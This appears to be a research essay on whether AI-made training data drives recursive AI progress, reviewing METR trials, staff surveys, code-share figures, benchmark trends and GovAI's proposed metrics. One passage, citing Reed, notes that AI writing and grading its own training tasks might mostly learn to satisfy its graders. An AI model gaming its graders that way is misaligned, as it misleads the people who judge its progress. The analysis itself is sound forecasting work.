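Neither forecasting model includes a direct effect of AI capability on training data. If an AI writes better problems for its successor, the models represent this as a feedback loop only when the improvement first increases sales. The calibration still implicitly includes some of the effect, because measured software efficiency includes gains from better data.

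As an illustration, one can add the missing arrow. Suppose better AI adds useful data faster, in the same way that output does in the fuller model. The condition becomes:

*research loop + (data gained from capability × capability gained from data) > 1*

If 1% more capability lets a company add useful data 0.8% faster, and 1% more data raises capability by 0.5%, the data loop has a strength of 0.4. The table combines the calibrated research loop, which has a strength of about 0.6, with data loops of invented strengths.

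| Research loop | Data loop | Total | What happens without more people or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | Progress slows |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Progress slows, but less quickly |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Progress slows |

In the third row, neither loop can sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together can. A forecaster who modelled only research would expect progress to slow.

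The fourth row corrects for counting the same gains twice. The research loop's strength of 0.6 was calibrated as if research produced all past software progress. If half of that progress came from data that research effort did not produce, the research loop's strength is only 0.3, and the data loop would need a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Anyone adding a data loop to an existing estimate should therefore first remove the past gains from data from the research loop.

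Elasticities can also fall as a loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of a process and progress then stalls because AI can't improve the rest. For example, if training depends on two algorithms that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, the total compute can't fall by more than half, as under Amdahl's law. The data loop would stall similarly if AI wrote ever better mathematics problems but couldn't write good ones for other skills its successor needed.

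Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, while post-training data may be easier to expand and automate. This fits the evidence on individual methods: using a stronger model to rewrite web text helps little, while new training tasks have more room to improve. But nobody has measured either elasticity in the data loop, so the loop's strength could be close to zero or large enough to matter a great deal.

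### Whether AI can supply the data

Davidson and Houlden count data as part of "software" in their model and assume that research labour improves it along with the rest. A reader objected that much recent progress came from having enough compute to use an existing stock of text, such as the internet and most books, and that more AI researchers could not find another like it. Davidson agreed that not thinking carefully about data was one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most work on the intelligence explosion.

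He expected that AI systems would have to find untapped sources of data, build virtual environments and carry out tasks themselves to produce examples. He doubted that they would have anything as easy to use as the internet. But internet text teaches many real-world tasks poorly, and abundant AI labour might do much better by writing curricula for the skills that most need to improve. The reader replied that the weakness significantly limited how much the model should change anyone's mind.

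This seems right, particularly because the model's upper limit also depends on data. Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve lists ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do. The three that concern data are learning from more of it, making more of it relevant and presenting it better. Multiplying the guesses for these three gives a gain of between about 90 and 300 million times, which is at least half of the listed room for improvement on a logarithmic scale. Forethought also warns that generating high-quality data may take a lot of compute, which companies did not need when people had already written the text.

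If most progress came from algorithms that work better at larger scales, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will struggle to continue it. In the most optimistic argument for data, Anson Ho suggests that this limit may apply less to better data, and that building better RL environments might be enough for an intelligence explosion. He doesn't know how far this could go, and notes that gains from data might also depend on scale. Data filters, for example, help large models less than small ones. He expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against an extreme acceleration, though he puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

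Chan and colleagues doubt that people can write useful demonstrations for AI that outperforms them, so progress will depend on models learning from their own attempts. Data should therefore limit progress least in fields with quick feedback, which in their view include AI research.

The research loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could keep getting better at optimising training while improving slowly at running a business or developing medicines. On this view, AI-made data could support an acceleration in AI research without producing the general superintelligence that many forecasts expect soon afterwards. Progress in narrow capabilities might still lead to broad ones, for instance if the AI found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

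In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed's case for a strict data bottleneck is mostly about broad capabilities. One of his arguments is that some of the necessary data does not exist yet. For example, whether customers will like a product depends on preferences they reveal only when someone offers it to them. No simulation inside a data centre can supply this information, however intelligent the AI running it. He also compares training on today's text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games, because most writing describes tasks without recording how to do them.

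Reed makes an exception for coding, where the text is the task itself, but he warns that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs. AI that wrote and graded its own training tasks could therefore appear to accelerate while mostly learning to satisfy its graders. The risk is smaller for goals a laboratory can measure directly, such as the compute needed to reach a given loss, and greater for research taste, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was right.

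Reed thinks the missing data will come from deploying AI throughout the economy. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, this is the loop in which capability raises output, which produces more data. They leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

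## What current measurements of speed-up capture

Companies and outside researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about how AI affects its own development, most of it on either the productivity of people who use AI tools or how fast capabilities improve. Productivity measurements leave out the effect of AI-generated training data, while capability measurements include that effect but don't isolate it.

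| Evidence | What it measures | Gains from AI-made data |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with developers | Labour speed-up for coding | Left out |
| Staff surveys | Labour speed-up, as people perceive it | Mostly left out |
| AI's share of code or research work | How much work AI does, not how much faster the work goes | Left out, apart from the work of building data pipelines |
| Researchers' estimates of progress | Speed-up of software progress | Depends on how each person reads the question |
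| Trends in benchmark scores | Speed-up of overall progress, from all causes | Included, but not separated |

### Trials with developers

METR has run the most direct tests of the labour speed-up. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list real tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This error is one reason to distrust self-reported speed-ups.

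METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing from the trial. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 without it.

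Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she holds back the two long tasks from the trial, it measures a time saving of 4%. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut her time from 80 hours to about 42, a saving of 47%. METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but a few tasks can account for nearly all the time saved, as in this extreme example.

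Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took, since developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as no longer reliable. METR could instead set the tasks itself, pay more for short and intense experiments, or assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This last design would stop developers from choosing tasks strategically, but it would probably deter even more of the people who rely on AI.

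Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure the contribution of AI-made data. The trial compares developers who have the coding assistant with developers who don't, so the result would be the same if the assistant's maker also had it write a million mathematics solutions to train its successor. Better data may still have made the assistant more useful, so it can raise the measured speed-up from one year to the next.

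### Staff surveys

Surveys avoid the selection problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. By October 2026, informal polls gave 12x for the company's best internal model. The Indian Express describes that figure as double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The AI Futures Project uses answers like these to help set the uplift in its forecasts.

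METR had already objected to an earlier survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) said the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Another difficulty is that people can work faster without producing much more of value. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in a tenth of the time is not ten times as useful if the dashboard was barely worth building. METR (2026) therefore surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, defining value as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

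Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree widely about what a given survey answer implies for overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace through staff productivity would take an uplift of around 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this and guessed that about 5x would be enough, or perhaps 8x on the AI Futures Project's model. Under Redwood Research's rule, a 40x labour speed-up would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt also thought the real speed-up was much smaller than the surveys suggest. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

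None of these surveys seems designed to capture AI-made data. An engineer asked how much more productive AI makes her will probably compare a day's work with and without an AI assistant. Someone whose job is to produce synthetic data might answer differently, since that job wouldn't exist without a model, but most staff don't have such jobs.

### Shares of code and research work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speed-up requires evidence from inside companies. Companies most often report the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* reports that AI writes 50% of new code at Google.

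The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its work. If AI writes 80% of the code and people write as much as they did before, the company produces five times as much code. If the total hasn't changed, people write a fifth of what they used to and have time for other work. Any extra code may also be worth little, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

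The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. For researchers who spend half their time coding, METR's simplest formula gives an uplift of 2.8x from eight times as much code, but only 2x if half of that code is padding.

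Anthropic also tracks how much of its R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Relieving people of 26% of their work would, by itself, make them at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). The total effect could be larger, because AI also assists with much of the other 74%, and staff told METR that assistance still mattered more than autonomous work.

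All these figures measure AI's contribution as a worker. For example, a pipeline that generates a million training problems might consist of a few hundred lines of code. If AI wrote those lines, they count towards AI's share of the code, but the problems don't. A company could therefore speed up its progress considerably by using a much better model to write the problems, without changing any of these figures.

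### Researchers' estimates of progress

In late 2024, *AI 2027* asked four researchers at leading companies to estimate how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress, and most of their answers were between 1.1x and 1.2x. With later responses added, there were five answers: about 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x.

Lifland thought these were probably overestimates. Respondents tend not to account enough for the difference between faster labour and faster progress, and the other answers of at least two suggested they hadn't understood it. If a researcher who answered 1.2x was describing labour, Redwood Research's rule would give about 1.1x for software progress. The *AI 2027* website used 1.05x for December 2024, although part of the gap may be because the two comparisons allowed different older models.

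It is also unclear whether the respondents counted AI-generated data. The question asked about the effect of "AI assistance", which suggests a tool that helps a researcher, but someone working on reasoning models could reasonably have included the attempts those models generate for training. With so few answers, one person's interpretation could noticeably change the result.

Google DeepMind's statements from the autumn of 2026 have a similar ambiguity. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between, but both statements could also have been true at once. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be contributing more and more while progress continues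 at the old rate. A model that writes training data also helps to build its successor, even if it does no research.

### Trends in capability

Benchmark trends include every cause of progress, so using them doesn't require deciding what counts as work. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models' scores. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

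This acceleration can't be credited to automated research, because several other things changed over the same few months. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, so the amount of AI-generated data grew. They also used more compute for this training and let models use more compute when answering. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's static-role rule, a company without automated researchers could have done all of this.

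The timing also suggests that AI's contribution to research played little part in the acceleration. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that its capability index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of task length shows a smaller acceleration in October 2024. At that time, researchers at leading companies mostly reported speed-ups of 1.1x to 1.3x, and a few months later METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down.

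The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that situation. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. This roughly fits the idea that training on checkable problems caused the acceleration. The evidence is weak, though, because WeirdML V2 is the only exception and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

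The more recent acceleration at Anthropic is more plausibly due to automated research, but its estimated size depends on where the trend is split. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimates from the spring. When the trend is split at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86x. When it is split one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28x. The higher estimate relied heavily on one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview.

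METR's later estimate of 1.9x is more reliable because it also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae reports that this is why it exceeds the 1.7x in Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also thought that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

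METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI "to do R&D", which sounds like research work. But the index would rise just as much if Anthropic's models had become better at writing training problems, and the published findings don't say how METR treated such gains. The difference could be large for a forecast that counts only research work. Suppose AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 (80%), and the contributions simply add up:

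| Source of AI's contribution | Pace without AI research work | Speed-up from AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| All from research work | 1.18 | 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6x |
| Half from research work, half from better AI-made data | 1.54 | 1.9 / 1.54 = 1.2x |

The equal split is invented, but nothing public rules it out. METR may have been able to tell whether it is right, because it saw Anthropic's figures on algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency, training compute by area and spending on AI agents, but Anthropic's redactions hide most of the key evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that sharing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The same uncertainty affects estimates of whether AI's help with research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

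### Tests that would separate the routes

A company could measure the value of AI-made data with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect. It would train one model with AI-made data and another without, using the same total compute for each. If that total is 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes 2 × 10^23, the model that uses the data should get only 8 × 10^23 for training. Otherwise, some of the gain attributed to the data would come from extra compute.

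A complete ban on AI-made data would not be very informative for reasoning models, since it would rule out training on their own attempts. It would be more useful to change which model makes the data. The company could also change the recipe and train a successor on each combination. With invented benchmark scores, the results might look like this:

| | Last year's recipe | This year's recipe |
|---|---|---|
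| Last year's model makes the data | 40 | 44 |
| This year's model makes the data | 46 | 53 |

With last year's recipe, the newer model's data adds 6 points. These required no research, so they belong in the baseline under the static-role rule. With last year's model, the new recipe adds 4 points, which count as a speed-up from AI only to the extent that AI designed the recipe. The two changes together add 13 points, so the remaining 3 come from combining them, and any way of dividing those 3 between the model and the recipe is somewhat arbitrary. Repeating the test every year would show whether AI-made data contributes more as models improve. The tests would need to be fairly large, because the value of data can change with scale.

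To find out who designed the recipe, the company would need records of who proposed each improvement, who implemented it and how much it helped in tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes similar records for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. Staff would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. A company could ask the same questions about its data recipes. The answers would still be subjective, and GovAI's researchers warn that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Anthropic already has some records of this kind, since it showed METR data attributing progress to particular members of staff.

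Spending figures could help too. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research. The figures would also need a separate category for generating and grading training data. GovAI suggests that a shift of compute towards running models internally could be a sign of automation, but a company also runs its models more when it generates more attempts for reinforcement learning. Suppose the share of a company's compute used to run models internally grows from 10% to 30%. AI is probably doing more of the research if coding agents account for the increase, but if training attempts account for it, the company may only be making more data.

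GovAI proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, several of them about oversight. These are the ones that bear most closely on the source of a speed-up:

| Metric | What it could show about AI-made data | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's performance on R&D tasks | Nothing directly | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Staff views on productivity | Little, unless the survey asks about data | Anthropic |
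| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Includes gains from data, but doesn't separate them from other causes | Outside researchers, as estimates for the whole industry |
| Distribution of compute | Its cost, if data generation has a separate category | OpenAI, in part |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Little, since both data generation and automated research raise it | Still to be calculated when GovAI proposed it |

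OpenAI reported that AI coding's share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues describe companies' reporting as incomplete and uneven. What companies do publish can also mislead. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

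Companies are unlikely to publish the results of data ablations or a detailed breakdown of their compute, for the reasons McCandlish gave. GovAI recommends that governments set up confidential reporting on how companies distribute their compute and what share of their spending goes to it, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. Companies could also report ablation results confidentially to governments or outside auditors. An auditor could then publish a rough estimate of how much of the speed-up comes from research work and how much from AI-made data, without revealing any of the recipes.
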